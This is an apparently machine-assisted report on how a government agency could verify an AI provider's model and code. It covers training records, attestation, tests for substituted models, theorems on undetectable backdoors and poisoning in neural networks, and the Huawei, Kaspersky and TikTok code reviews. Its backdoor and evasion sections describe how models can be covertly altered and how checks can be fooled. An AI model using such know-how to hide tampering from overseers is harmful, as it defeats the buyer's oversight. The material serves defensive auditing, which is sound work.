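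All of these methods establish that the declared data produced the weights, but not that the data is harmless. If the bribed engineer adds poisoned documents before anyone computes the hashes, every repeated stretch will still match. The record still has some value, because the engineer cannot later remove the documents without breaking the tree, and an investigator who learns what to look for can find them.

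Banerjee and Aarne list what a full record might contain for each training step, including the weights before and after, the batch of data and the random seeds, and expect storage to become a major bottleneck. A model with a trillion parameters might need roughly 12 bytes per parameter to save its training state, or 12 terabytes per checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint at each of 100,000 steps would take 1.2 million terabytes, while saving one every thousand steps would take 1,200.

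Most providers could at least sign their checkpoints. Banerjee and Aarne recommend a cryptographically signed record of each one, with its data sources, training settings and test results. The signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the key-holder approved it, and the sequence of records shows which version came from which. These records do not show what happened between checkpoints, and a compromised product can carry a valid signature, as happened with SolarWinds. The key should therefore belong to people who do not train models. The provider could also deposit each checkpoint's hash with an outside party on the day it is made, which would reveal nothing about the model but would prevent anyone from rewriting the history later.

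### From reviewed weights to the model being served

In the agency's plan, the machine-learning specialist records a hash of the weights in week five. Every night, the server could compute the hash of the file it has loaded and send it to the agency. The specialist should hash the file in the form that will run, because providers often compress a model before serving it, which changes the hash. A larger problem is that the provider's engineers control the server, and one who can swap the weights can probably also make the server report the old hash.

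Banerjee and Aarne would therefore prefer a check that the hardware enforces. In attestation, a processor measures the software as it loads and signs the measurement with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the measured software also checks the hash of the weights, the agency can verify the signature and encrypt its files so that only that machine can open them. The encryption prevents the provider from attesting one machine and sending the work to another. The agency then has to trust the manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key. In 2025 academic researchers extracted such keys from Intel server processors in an attack called TEE.fail, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which some data centre staff have but outsiders seldom do.

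Without such hardware, the agency can still test the answers. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical test of whether answers from the service and answers from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same distribution. The paper's audit found that about a third of the services offering Meta's Llama models deviated from the reference weights, according to *One Token Is Enough* (2026).

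However, a deviation can have an innocent cause. The rounding that disturbs training also affects a finished model, because a server groups requests into batches of varying size, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a model received the same input 1,000 times, with all deliberate randomness switched off, and gave 80 different outputs. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents a partial remedy that made the results of a model's linear layers identical on three generations of GPU. Honest providers also choose their own system prompts and sampling settings. *CertClaim* (2026) argues that earlier tests compare a service with one fixed configuration, so an honest provider who changes a setting looks like one who has substituted a model.

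Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two. They run the claimed model over each answer and calculate how improbable its words are. If s is the surprise of a token (minus the logarithm of its probability), H the average surprise the model would expect at that point and σ² the variance, the score of an answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

with the sums taken over all its tokens. An honest change of settings shifts the scores of all answers together, and the test absorbs most of this by adjusting one parameter, the sampling temperature. A substitute model that handles one request in ten leaves a few answers with very high scores. The test counts those above 3 and raises the alarm if there are more than honest configurations would produce. At 26 services that the team classed as honest, it gave a false alarm in at most 6.9 per cent of audits. But it flagged a service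 that openly added its own system prompt in 79 per cent of audits with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. The agency's summariser will certainly have a system prompt, so its reviewers would have to include that prompt when they calibrate the test.

Miao, Huang and colleagues' *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that does not require the model's weights. The tester repeatedly asks a service to pick a letter, a number or a colour at random. Models pick some answers more often than others, and the frequencies form a fingerprint that the tester can compare with that of a trusted service. Karvonen and colleagues instead have the provider and the tester share a random seed. A language model's server typically picks each token by adding random noise to the candidates' scores and taking the highest. The same seed produces the same noise, so a tester who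 re-runs the model gets the same token more than 98 per cent of the time. Larger discrepancies suggest that something else has changed.

| Test | What the tester needs | Cost | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | The claimed model's weights and a GPU | 200 requests, under $0.16, and 2–8 minutes of GPU time | Caught a substitute handling 10% of requests in at least 69% of audits, in 13 of 16 settings | Almost always missed the model's previous release when its developer served it with long answers |
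| Miao and colleagues | A trusted service running the same model | 250 requests, $0.003–0.048 | High detection rates across 240 pairings of models, when the substitute handled every request | An operator can recognise the questions and send them to the genuine model |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The weights, the seed and the sampling settings | No extra computing for the provider; the tester re-runs each answer | Almost perfect detection of heavy compression within 300 tokens | Differences between GPU types can mask small changes |

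Most of this work is about providers who save money by serving a cheaper model. *IMMACULATE* (2026), which has the provider prove parts of its computation to an auditor, explicitly assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 per cent of queries and never in a way that raises its costs. At that rate, a random sample of 44 queries would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one dishonest answer. The bribed engineer has different aims. If the doctored model handled only the care company's 40 files out of, say, 20,000, the auditor would need about 2,300 queries for the same assurance. Even if the doctored model handled every file, it could be the same size as the original and write summaries that look just as typical, so it might well pass a test based on the general style of its answers.

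Re-running the agency's own files with a shared seed looks more promising. The reviewers could keep the approved weights in the review room and replay a random selection of real summaries there. A doctored summary would probably contain words that the approved weights would not have produced. However, Karvonen and colleagues tested their method on compression, sampling errors and simulated bugs, and it may not work as well against someone trying to evade it. Cryptographic proof that a given model produced a given answer would be stronger, but the figures they quote for a 13-billion-parameter model work out at about 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer, plus 23 days of preparation.

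### From weights to behaviour

An agency that knows exactly which weights will summarise its files may still be unable to find out everything they do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two theorems about this, which people often confuse. Both concern classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. Whoever holds the backdoor's secret key can alter any input slightly to get the decision they want. "Undetectable" means that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

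The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, as does most of modern cryptography. Under that assumption, a malicious trainer can backdoor any classifier so that nobody without the key can feasibly find a single input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. Seeing examples of backdoored inputs does not help anyone make new ones without the key. Testers who can only send queries therefore cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. The theorem does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden from someone who can inspect the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues did not try to disguise the mechanism, and a reviewer with the weights might notice it without being able to trigger it.

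The white-box theorem applies even when the reviewer has all the weights and the training data, but it covers far fewer models. Its main case is a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer of a small network consists of fixed random numbers and training adjusts only the layer above. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as the designers of quantum-resistant encryption also assume, no efficient test can tell whether the network contains a backdoor. A companion result for networks with one hidden layer of a common type relies on a different hardness assumption. To plant the backdoor, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data. A reviewer who repeated the training run would therefore get matching weights and miss the tampering, unless they had supplied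 the random numbers or checked where they came from.

The developer of a commercial language model, by contrast, adjusts all the layers over many steps, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the random starting values would survive that training. Their white-box theorem therefore does not settle whether inspecting a language model's weights would work. Their black-box theorem carries over more easily, at least as a warning, because a trainer who controls a language model's weights can build cryptographic functions into them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that researchers have since done this with transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

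Later work has extended the white-box result, but only under certain conditions. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) proved that undetectable backdoors can be added after any training method, provided that honest developers also obfuscate their networks after training. The proof assumes a very strong form of obfuscation, which turns a program into an unreadable equivalent and is still far too slow for practical use. Extending the result to language models requires a further assumption about hiding messages in text, and the researchers call their constructions purely theoretical. The theorem gives buyers a reason to be suspicious of a provider who obfuscates the weights before handing them over.

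Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, removed the limit to shallow networks. Their network may have many layers, but the first must be a fixed random matrix that compresses n input numbers into m, the remaining layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the owner's advantage over everyone else in finding such inputs grows roughly as 2^(n/m). The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, which limits how well any test can tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. Developers ordinarily train a language model's first layer too, so the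 theorem does not cover language models built that way.

Some results favour the defender. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who must decide, as each input arrives, whether it is the trigger. The attacker cannot choose the trigger, which is drawn at random, and the altered model may differ from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. With unlimited computing power, the defender succeeds almost always if and only if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the functions in the model's class are. With realistic computing power, the defender can succeed for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently from examples, but cannot succeed for the much broader class of all reasonably small circuits if strong obfuscation exists. Large neural networks can represent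 very complicated circuits, so the positive result for efficiently learnable classes may not apply to them.

The bribed engineer would probably train the model on poisoned examples, which is simpler than any of these methods. Kaneko proved that such a backdoor cannot have cryptographic protection if the attacker's rule enters training only through the labels, meaning which examples carry the malicious answer. If training on m labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with m labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

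Experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this. When the secret rule depended on one position in a list of numbers, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. When the rule mixed all 16 positions with secret weights, accuracy was about 50 per cent for both sides, no better than guessing. The proof assumes the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, which an agency lacks before anything has gone wrong. It also excludes an insider who edits the weights directly. However, Kaneko used an existing search technique to obtain usable examples from the model itself when the trigger was a combination of up to about eight phrases.

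A buyer might also remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but is wrong on 15 per cent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program work out x + u and y − u, and has it add the two results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who corrupted the program for a particular x and y gains nothing, because the program receives that pair only by chance. The paper proves similar guarantees for machine-learning models, with only black-box access, when the correct answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain simple logical rules. Its example is a tax authority that buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The benefits agency could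 perhaps use the method on a simple numerical risk score, but nobody knows of any such structure in the correct summary of a fraud file.

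## Government reviews of Huawei and other vendors

Governments have inspected foreign suppliers' code for more than twenty years. Britain's review of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, has the fullest public record. The reviewers had Huawei's consent, a secure building and ten years of practice. They found hundreds of flaws, but for most of that time they could not show that the code they reviewed was the code running in Britain's networks.

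### A review centre that Huawei owned

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010, under an agreement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei owned and funded it. The intelligence agency GCHQ directed its work, and GCHQ's cyber security arm, the NCSC, later took over that role.

MPs saw a conflict of interest in Huawei employing the roughly 20 staff of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), and wanted GCHQ to employ them instead. In the UK government's *Huawei cyber security review* (2013), the national security adviser, Sir Kim Darroch, rejected the idea. He called the centre a model for collaboration with the private sector, The Independent reported, but let GCHQ direct its senior appointments. He also recommended an oversight board, which the government set up in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security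 Centre later chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy and other members from government and the telecoms companies. Under the terms of reference in the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018*, members worked by consensus, but the chair could settle a disagreement.

By the end of 2020 the centre had 39 staff. All permanent staff needed the same clearance as members of the intelligence services. This typically took six months, and colleagues escorted new recruits until it came through. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 after starting work, and another in 2018. With eight weeks for its whole review, the benefits agency could only use people who already held such a clearance.

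The centre mainly did product evaluations, which examined one Huawei product by itself, and solution evaluations, which examined a network that an operator had built from several products. The NCSC wanted every relevant product to have a product evaluation at least every two years.

| Year of work | Product evaluations | Solution evaluations | Builds matched to their source code |
|---|---|---|---|
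| 2017 | 27 | 3 | One product, which no operator was able to install |
| 2018 | 39 | 3 | Checks on further pilot products unfinished |
| 2019 | 42 | 4 | 8 |
| 2020 | 24 | 5 | 8 |

The centre produced 30 reports in 2020, including one on software quality. That was fewer than the year before, mostly because of the pandemic, as staff could do the core work only inside the secure building.

The reviewers sent each finding to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei at the same time. They could make an exception for a flaw of national significance, and did so in 2019, when they withheld the details from Huawei while the operators protected themselves.

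Ernst & Young audited the centre's independence every year at the government's expense and reported no major concerns, though it did find lapses. Three reports on minor flaws reached Huawei early in 2019. In 2020 Huawei missed the agreed deadline for six of the nine pieces of hardware that the centre requested. The letter giving the centre's director control over money and hiring expired late that December, and Huawei was slow to issue another. The auditors' remit excluded the question of whether Huawei should own the centre. The best evidence of the reviewers' independence is probably what they wrote about Huawei.

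### What the reviewers found

In 2018 the centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to the operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019*. Many were basic and serious, including default passwords, weak cryptography, and stack overflows, in which an overlong message overwrites neighbouring memory and may let an attacker take control of the machine.

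The reviewers also compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. In the older version, they counted 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, from four releases, as well as 304 partial copies. Huawei had cut the complete copies to six in the newer version, but that version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL flaws, some dating from 2006. An accurate software bill of materials would have exposed these problems without anyone reading the code, but Huawei would have needed to know what the product contained to write one.

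The standard functions for copying data in memory do not check whether the data will fit, so Huawei's coding rules required safer versions that do. The reviewers also found that about 11 per cent of direct calls to memory-copying functions still went to unsafe ones on one circuit board that handled traffic from untrusted sources. Some code used a function with "safe" in its name that accepted the size limit, discarded it and called the unsafe function. Searching the source for the unsafe function's name would have missed these calls, but the reviewers had counted calls in the compiled program. The HCSEC Oversight Board wrote that developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

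This was a kind of concealment, though probably by programmers who wanted to pass an internal check. The benefits agency might find something similar if a provider's engineers had a rule that two people must approve every change to the model, but one of them routinely approved changes without looking. Its reviewers should therefore examine some actual approvals as well as the rule.

In 2019 the reviewers found critical flaws in equipment for fixed broadband lines, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* calls extraordinary action. Huawei fixed the flaws on time, but its patch added a command that switched off another layer of protective checks, so the patch also needed review.

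The reviewers also had to repeat work because Huawei supplied five versions of its 5G base station to four British operators. Huawei said all five came from one global product line, but the patches were so large that the centre had to analyse each operator's code separately. It could not rely on reviews from other countries either. If a hospital has reviewed an AI product, a bank considering the same product should therefore ask which version the hospital saw.

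By the end of 2020 Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* found no overall improvement in the company's engineering quality. The centre had much less success in changing how Huawei wrote software than in getting individual flaws repaired, although the company had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on that change.

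### Why the board gave only limited assurance

In its *Annual Report 2016*, the board still considered the risks to national security "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018 it offered only "limited assurance", partly because nobody could trace the code the centre examined to the programs in the operators' equipment.

The centre had first tried to show binary equivalence in 2011 and failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending Banbury only the source code for the features that British operators had bought. When Huawei delivered all the code again in 2017, every new package contained more than the old one, which meant the reviewers had worked for years from incomplete material. The board did not accuse Huawei of hiding anything, and the team may have thought the rest of the code was irrelevant. Trying to build the product is a good test of whether a provider has handed over everything,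 since a build with missing files will usually fail or produce a different binary.

Once it had the full code, the centre found problems in Huawei's build process. The computers that compiled the software still held source code and other leftovers from earlier builds. Some of the tools could produce different results from the same input, and components with the same version number had different contents. The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. By early 2019 the NCSC had only limited confidence that Huawei itself could tell what was in any given build.

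The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to trace each installed program to its code and the programmers who wrote it. If a company cannot do that, an employee might add something during a build without leaving a record that identifies the change or its author, although the reports do not describe any tampering. The benefits agency's reviewers could test for this with little effort by choosing a recent release of the summariser and asking the provider to show who made each change.

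By the 2020 report, the centre had verified eight builds. But Huawei had produced them through a special project for Britain, and its normal process still did not yield matching builds, so the NCSC doubted that the results would last.

The board was also cautious because many Huawei products ran on another company's old operating system. Mainstream support for that system would end in 2020, years before the products were due for replacement, and a flaw in any one program on it could expose everything else running on it. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 per cent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019. A year later, after further repairs and the retirement of some old equipment, a quarter still needed to be updated or replaced.

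Limited assurance was still useful. The NCSC wrote that it could offer even this much only because the centre's work had made the defects fairly well understood in Britain. Operators could keep vulnerable equipment away from untrusted traffic, and the NCSC could order specific repairs. The NCSC was much less confident about new products, because Huawei's teams worked so differently that reviewing one product revealed little about the next.

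The NCSC did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects. It saw them as failures of basic engineering and security hygiene that many different attackers could exploit. That is a sensible explanation for the 70 copies of OpenSSL, since an intelligence service that wanted secret access would have little reason to leave flaws its rivals could also use. But the judgement covers only the defects that the centre found. A deliberate flaw can look exactly like a careless one and would be easy to overlook among several hundred careless ones. The reports contain no evidence of a backdoor, but the reviewers could not have ruled one out with the code in this state and most builds unverified.

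### Sanctions and silence

A change in Huawei's supplies ended its future in British 5G networks. In May 2019 the United States restricted exports to the company. The centre that reviewed its equipment belonged to Huawei, so it had trouble buying testing tools. In November 2020 Huawei moved the centre into a separate subsidiary, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the American list of restricted companies. Meanwhile Huawei had begun replacing American components with other makers' parts, which the reviewers would have had to study from scratch.

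After the United States tightened its sanctions on Huawei in May 2020, the NCSC was concerned that it and the centre could no longer provide sufficient assurance for some products. In July the UK government announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by 2027. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei* attributes the decision more to the sanctions' effect on supply than to a fundamental rethink of technical security.

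The centre also lost some freedom in 2020. The NCSC was supposed to decide alone which products it analysed, but a "contractual matter" arising from uncertainty over a new telecoms security bill limited that choice in practice. The board did not publish the details, but it insisted that no contract or negotiation should unduly constrain the NCSC's decisions and recorded that Huawei understood this. A buyer who chooses what to review can examine code the provider would rather keep out of the review, so the contract should give the buyer that right from the start.

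The public never knew exactly what the centre covered. When an MP asked in 2019 about the risk of evaluating 5G equipment after operators had installed it, the minister replied that the operators' commercial plans drove the programme. The minister also said that information about which equipment the centre had evaluated was commercially sensitive, according to Parallel Parliament, which republishes parliamentary records.

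Even the annual reports stopped after the 2021 edition. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, citing the *Telegraph*, attributed the decision not to publish to Nadine Dorries, then the culture secretary, and added that work in Banbury continued. The government has also replaced the oversight committee with what it calls "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

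Huawei's equipment remained in use throughout. The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* sets out restrictions, including a 35 per cent limit on the company's share of full-fibre access networks and the 2027 deadline for 5G. In Parallel Parliament's *Huawei* (2019), a minister explained that the major networks had direct access to the centre, but smaller operators could consult only the board's annual report. The smaller operators no longer receive that report.

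British policy now relies more on exclusion. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) reported that late amendments to a cyber security bill would let ministers restrict risky companies that supply technology to the country's essential services.

### What Microsoft and Kaspersky offered

Microsoft began its Government Security Program in 2003, after some governments began considering free software whose code anyone could read. Officials from participating countries can inspect the source code of Windows and other products through a controlled connection or at transparency centres, which Microsoft has opened in the United States, Belgium, Singapore, Brazil and China. More than 40 countries and international organisations have joined.

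The programme spreads the cost of access over many customers, and an AI company could copy it for the code around its models. But the programme has no equivalent of the Huawei board, and participants have published very little about what they found, so outsiders cannot tell whether the visitors spent months testing the code or a few days looking at selected files.

Access to source code did not always win a government's trust. China joined Microsoft's Government Security Program, which lets governments inspect Windows source code, in 2003. In 2014, its central procurement office excluded Windows 8 from a large government purchase of computers. State media linked the decision to Microsoft's withdrawal of support for Windows XP, which many Chinese offices still used. Inspecting the source code would not have protected them from losing that support.

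Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, offered its source code for review when it was already under suspicion. In September 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky products. The next month the company announced a transparency programme, and in 2018 it opened its first review centre in Zurich. Visitors could choose between an overview of its practices, a guided reading of critical code and a deeper review. They could also inspect updates, and compile the code to compare the result with the public product. On this last point, Kaspersky offered more than Huawei managed for most of its products.

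In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its software in the United States, and from updating it there after 29 September, although the company had proposed that an independent third party check its updates and code. The department decided that no such measure would be enough, because Russia could compel the company to cooperate and the software had deep access to customers' computers. Kaspersky complained that the decision was based on geopolitics and theoretical concerns rather than an evaluation of its products.

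The complaint is partly fair, since the department did not need to find a backdoor to reach its decision. But antivirus software must be able to read any file, send suspicious ones to its maker and accept new instructions several times a day. A reviewer could confirm that the software worked as Kaspersky described and still not know what instructions it would receive next year. In September 2024, an update removed Kaspersky's software from many American customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus program. Kaspersky had told customers about the transfer, but some had not realised it would be automatic.

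Huawei's reviewers could at least reduce the risk from bad engineering. The United States objected to Kaspersky because of what a government might later order the company to do, and inspecting the current code cannot rule that out. The same problem arises with any AI provider that can replace the model after the review.

### When reviewers might become attackers

Russia had long required foreign companies to submit to code reviews before selling certain security products there. In June 2017 Reuters reported that Cisco, IBM and SAP, among others, had agreed to such reviews. The FSB, Russia's main security service, had reviewed 13 Western products between 1996 and 2013, and 28 in the following three years. Symantec, an American security company, had stopped cooperating because it did not consider the testing laboratory independent enough of the Russian state.

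That October, Reuters reported a more worrying case, in which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let Echelon, a Russian company, review the source code of ArcSight, software the Pentagon used to alert its analysts to attacks on military networks. Echelon did the review under supervision at an HPE site outside Russia, and HPE said no code had left the premises. Echelon's president told Reuters that he had to report any vulnerabilities to the Russian authorities, but that he would tell the developer first.

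A review room gives little protection against reviewers using what they learn in an attack, since they can remember one flaw, or one kind of intrusion that the product fails to detect. Reuters found no evidence that anyone had used the ArcSight review in an attack, so the case shows only that the review created an opportunity for one.

Microsoft is less worried about such exposure. When the SolarWinds intruders viewed some of its source code in 2020, it said that this did not increase the risk to customers, because it designs its products on the assumption that attackers know the code. That policy is reasonable if a company's engineering is good enough to support it. It would have given little reassurance to an operator using Huawei's base stations, because an attacker who read their code could have found several hundred flaws to choose from.

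Congress responded with Section 1655 of the defence authorisation act for 2019, which bars the Defense Department from using information technology, cyber security, industrial control or weapons products unless the supplier discloses certain foreign reviews of source code. For products that the department uses or intends to use, the supplier must say whether it has let any government listed as a cyber security concern review the code since August 2013, or is obliged to. For non-commercial products developed for the department, the duty covers reviews by any foreign government. If a disclosure reveals a risk, the department can attach conditions to the contract. Open-source software, which anyone can read, is exempt.

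The law does not forbid foreign reviews. The department did not propose the contract clauses to implement it until November 2024. The section refers to code, so it is unclear whether a supplier would have to disclose that a foreign government had examined a model's weights.

The benefits agency has no such law to rely on, but it can ask its provider the same question, and should ask about weights as well as code. It should also ask what flaws earlier reviewers found and whether the provider has fixed them, because those reviewers already know about any that remain in the summariser.

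## The review of TikTok's code and recommendation algorithm

The code review TikTok agreed to was probably one of the largest any company has accepted. TikTok's product depends on machine learning far more than Huawei's base stations did. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *TikTok Inc. and ByteDance Ltd. v. Merrick B. Garland* (D.C. Circuit, 2024), a recommendation engine selects a pool of candidate videos for each user, and machine-learning models then rank them by their likely appeal. ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent, wrote the original code, and its engineers, some in China, kept developing it. American officials worried that the Chinese government could obtain data on the app's 170 million American users or covertly change which videos they saw.

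ByteDance spent two years negotiating with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies that examines foreign takeovers. In August 2022, ByteDance submitted its last draft of a national security agreement, which included code review as one of the main safeguards. The government never signed it, but TikTok carried out parts of the plan under the name Project Texas.

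### What TikTok opened to reviewers

A new subsidiary, TikTok U.S. Data Security (USDS), ran the American service on Oracle's servers, and Oracle also reviewed the code. TikTok's company statement *Facts Matter* (February 2025) describes five review centres. The first opened in Columbia, Maryland, in 2023, and the other four were in the United States, Britain and Australia. More than 100 analysts worked on the reviews. Oracle and other outside inspectors had access to the full source code, including the app, the server software, third-party libraries and the recommendation algorithms. The centres had guards, round-the-clock monitoring, and software that checked network traffic to stop proprietary code from leaving.

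Oracle also built the app from the code in the review centres. When the reviewer produces the program itself, it avoids much of the work of matching the code to the finished program, which occupied Huawei's reviewers for years. Under the proposed agreement, ByteDance's updates would stay in a review centre until Oracle had checked them. An AI buyer could ask for the same arrangement, although few providers would hand over their build process for a customer as small as the benefits agency.

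Nearly all of this information comes from TikTok. In *Has TikTok Implemented Project Texas?*, Perault (2024) described the project's progress after a company briefing and warned that his account relied entirely on what TikTok had told him. TikTok also partly funded his research centre. By May 2024, Oracle could shut down the American app by stopping its data flows. But two of the six planned outside monitors were missing because they were meant to check compliance with an agreement that had not been signed. USDS had no independent board, and the government had not agreed to review the risks that Oracle identified.

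TikTok's 2025 statement lists what the analysts examined but none of the flaws they found. Outsiders so far know much less about the results of this review than about those of the review of Huawei's code, even though TikTok said it had gone further than any other platform to protect American users' data.

### How long the code would take to read

The U.S. Department of Justice argued in its *Public Redacted Brief for Respondent* (2024) that the review was too large to do properly. ByteDance had told officials in 2022 that the platform contained two billion lines of code, about 40 times as many as Windows. A senior department official said in a sworn declaration filed with the brief that Oracle had estimated a review would take three years even if the code never changed. At the court hearing, the government's lawyer said the code was "changed 1,000 times every day", according to PhoneArena's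 *It could take up to three years to review TikTok's source code*.

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) found that programmers who reviewed their own work at 200 lines an hour or less caught more than half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing two billion lines would take 10 million hours. A team of 100 analysts, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need 50 years and would probably still miss many of the flaws.

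To finish in three years, as Oracle estimated, each of 100 analysts would have to review about 3,300 lines an hour. Oracle must therefore have assumed a lot of help from software, or far more people. The proposed agreement gave Oracle only 180 days for the first review, which would require each analyst to review roughly 20,000 lines an hour, or more than five a second.

One of TikTok's expert witnesses, who had designed code reviews for the government, described a combination of automated scans, comparison of copied open-source code with the public originals, and manual reading of selected parts. ByteDance would supply a software bill of materials. Reviewers would run the finished program in a secure environment to see how it behaved, and a second inspector would check Oracle's work. The witness also considered the code's total size misleading, because it covered all the servers as well as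 the app. The iPhone app had 18.6 million lines.

The table shows how such choices change the calculation for 100 analysts who read 200 lines an hour.

| What the analysts read | Lines | Time | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 2 billion | 50 years | Flaws that a careful reader overlooks |
| The iPhone app | 18.6 million | 5.6 months | Everything on the servers, including the ranking of videos |
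| A random 1 per cent | 20 million | 6 months | Any single altered passage, 99 times in 100 |
| Code that tools pick out | 8 million | 10 weeks | Anything the tools do not recognise as suspicious |
| One year's changes | 18 million | 5.5 months | Anything already in the code |

The row for tools is based on 60 per cent of the code matching public libraries exactly and scanners flagging 1 per cent of the rest. The row for changes is based on 1,000 changes a day, averaging 50 lines each. These figures are guesses, but they show why both sides could describe the same review so differently. With good tools, the review could be finished in 180 days, as TikTok promised, but people would read less than half a per cent of the code.

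Sampling works well for finding repeated mistakes. If programmers had used an unsafe function in 300 scattered places, a random 1 per cent of the code would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But it would almost certainly miss a single deliberate insertion. Another of TikTok's witnesses recommended giving priority to changes, which would be much less work than reviewing the existing code. The analysts could keep up with 1,000 changes a day if they averaged no more than about 110 lines each, but would have no time for anything else. They would also have to trust the code written before they started.

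In the benefits agency's plan, two engineers have 16 working days between them to review the serving code, the tool permissions and the list of libraries. Even if they spent all that time on the code, they could read only about 25,000 lines at this pace, a twentieth of the Claude Code leak. They should start with the parts that open, store and send the fraud files.

None of these figures includes the trained models that rank the videos. TikTok's witness acknowledged that the purpose of the review was not necessarily to inspect how the algorithm made its decisions, which depended mostly on the videos and on users' behaviour. Reviewers would look for ways somebody outside USDS and Oracle could secretly interfere with the engine once it was running. That is a reasonable aim for a code review, but it would not establish whether the models had already learned to favour some kinds of video.

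### Influence through ordinary features

The government's stronger argument did not depend on the amount of code. TikTok's staff can push a chosen video into more people's feeds, which the company calls heating, and viewers cannot tell when this happens. TikTok might heat videos about Taylor Swift or the World Cup to keep people watching, but staff could use the same feature to promote a video that the Chinese government wanted Americans to see. The code would be identical in both cases, so the U.S. Department of Justice argued that reading it could not show whether staff would use such features for "benign commercial ends, not malicious ones". The D.C. Circuit recorded that officials reached this conclusion even "assuming every line of Source Code could be monitored and verified".

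Watching the app from outside would not show whether Beijing had influenced the feed either. Suppose that China's government invaded an American ally and that videos criticising the alliance spread on TikTok. The feed would look the same whether the videos were popular, TikTok's curators considered them newsworthy, or somebody in Beijing had asked for them. Officials similarly worried that monitors who could see some data going to ByteDance might not know whether engineers there wanted it for maintenance or for espionage.

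TikTok's witness replied that the government had misunderstood the controls on heating. Each heating campaign had an identification number, and USDS would have to approve the campaign before any American saw its videos. Oracle and an outside monitor would compare the promotion software and its records with TikTok's written policies, and report any material inconsistency to the USDS board. The government could call for an audit at any time. For data, Oracle would rely on access controls, network settings and traffic logs at least as much as on reading code.

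This is a good answer to the claim that heating would be invisible. *Forbes* reported in 2023 that employees had used heating to promote their own accounts and those of people they knew, and records of who promoted which video would have helped expose them. But such records usually show what someone did, not why. Promoting a newsworthy video at Beijing's request could comply with a policy of promoting newsworthy videos. The staff approving promotions would also work for a company that ByteDance still owned, and the government predicted that they would not resist pressure.

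The benefits agency could face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The summariser might have a setting that lists companies to leave out because investigators have already cleared them, so that staff don't have to read about them again. An engineer who wanted to protect the care company could add it to that list. The code would have no flaw, so a reviewer who read only the code would approve it. The agency should therefore ask to see the list, the log of changes to it, and the investigators' decision on each company. This check would be more conclusive than any check on heating, because the agency can find out for itself whether an investigator cleared the company.

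### Why the court deferred to the government

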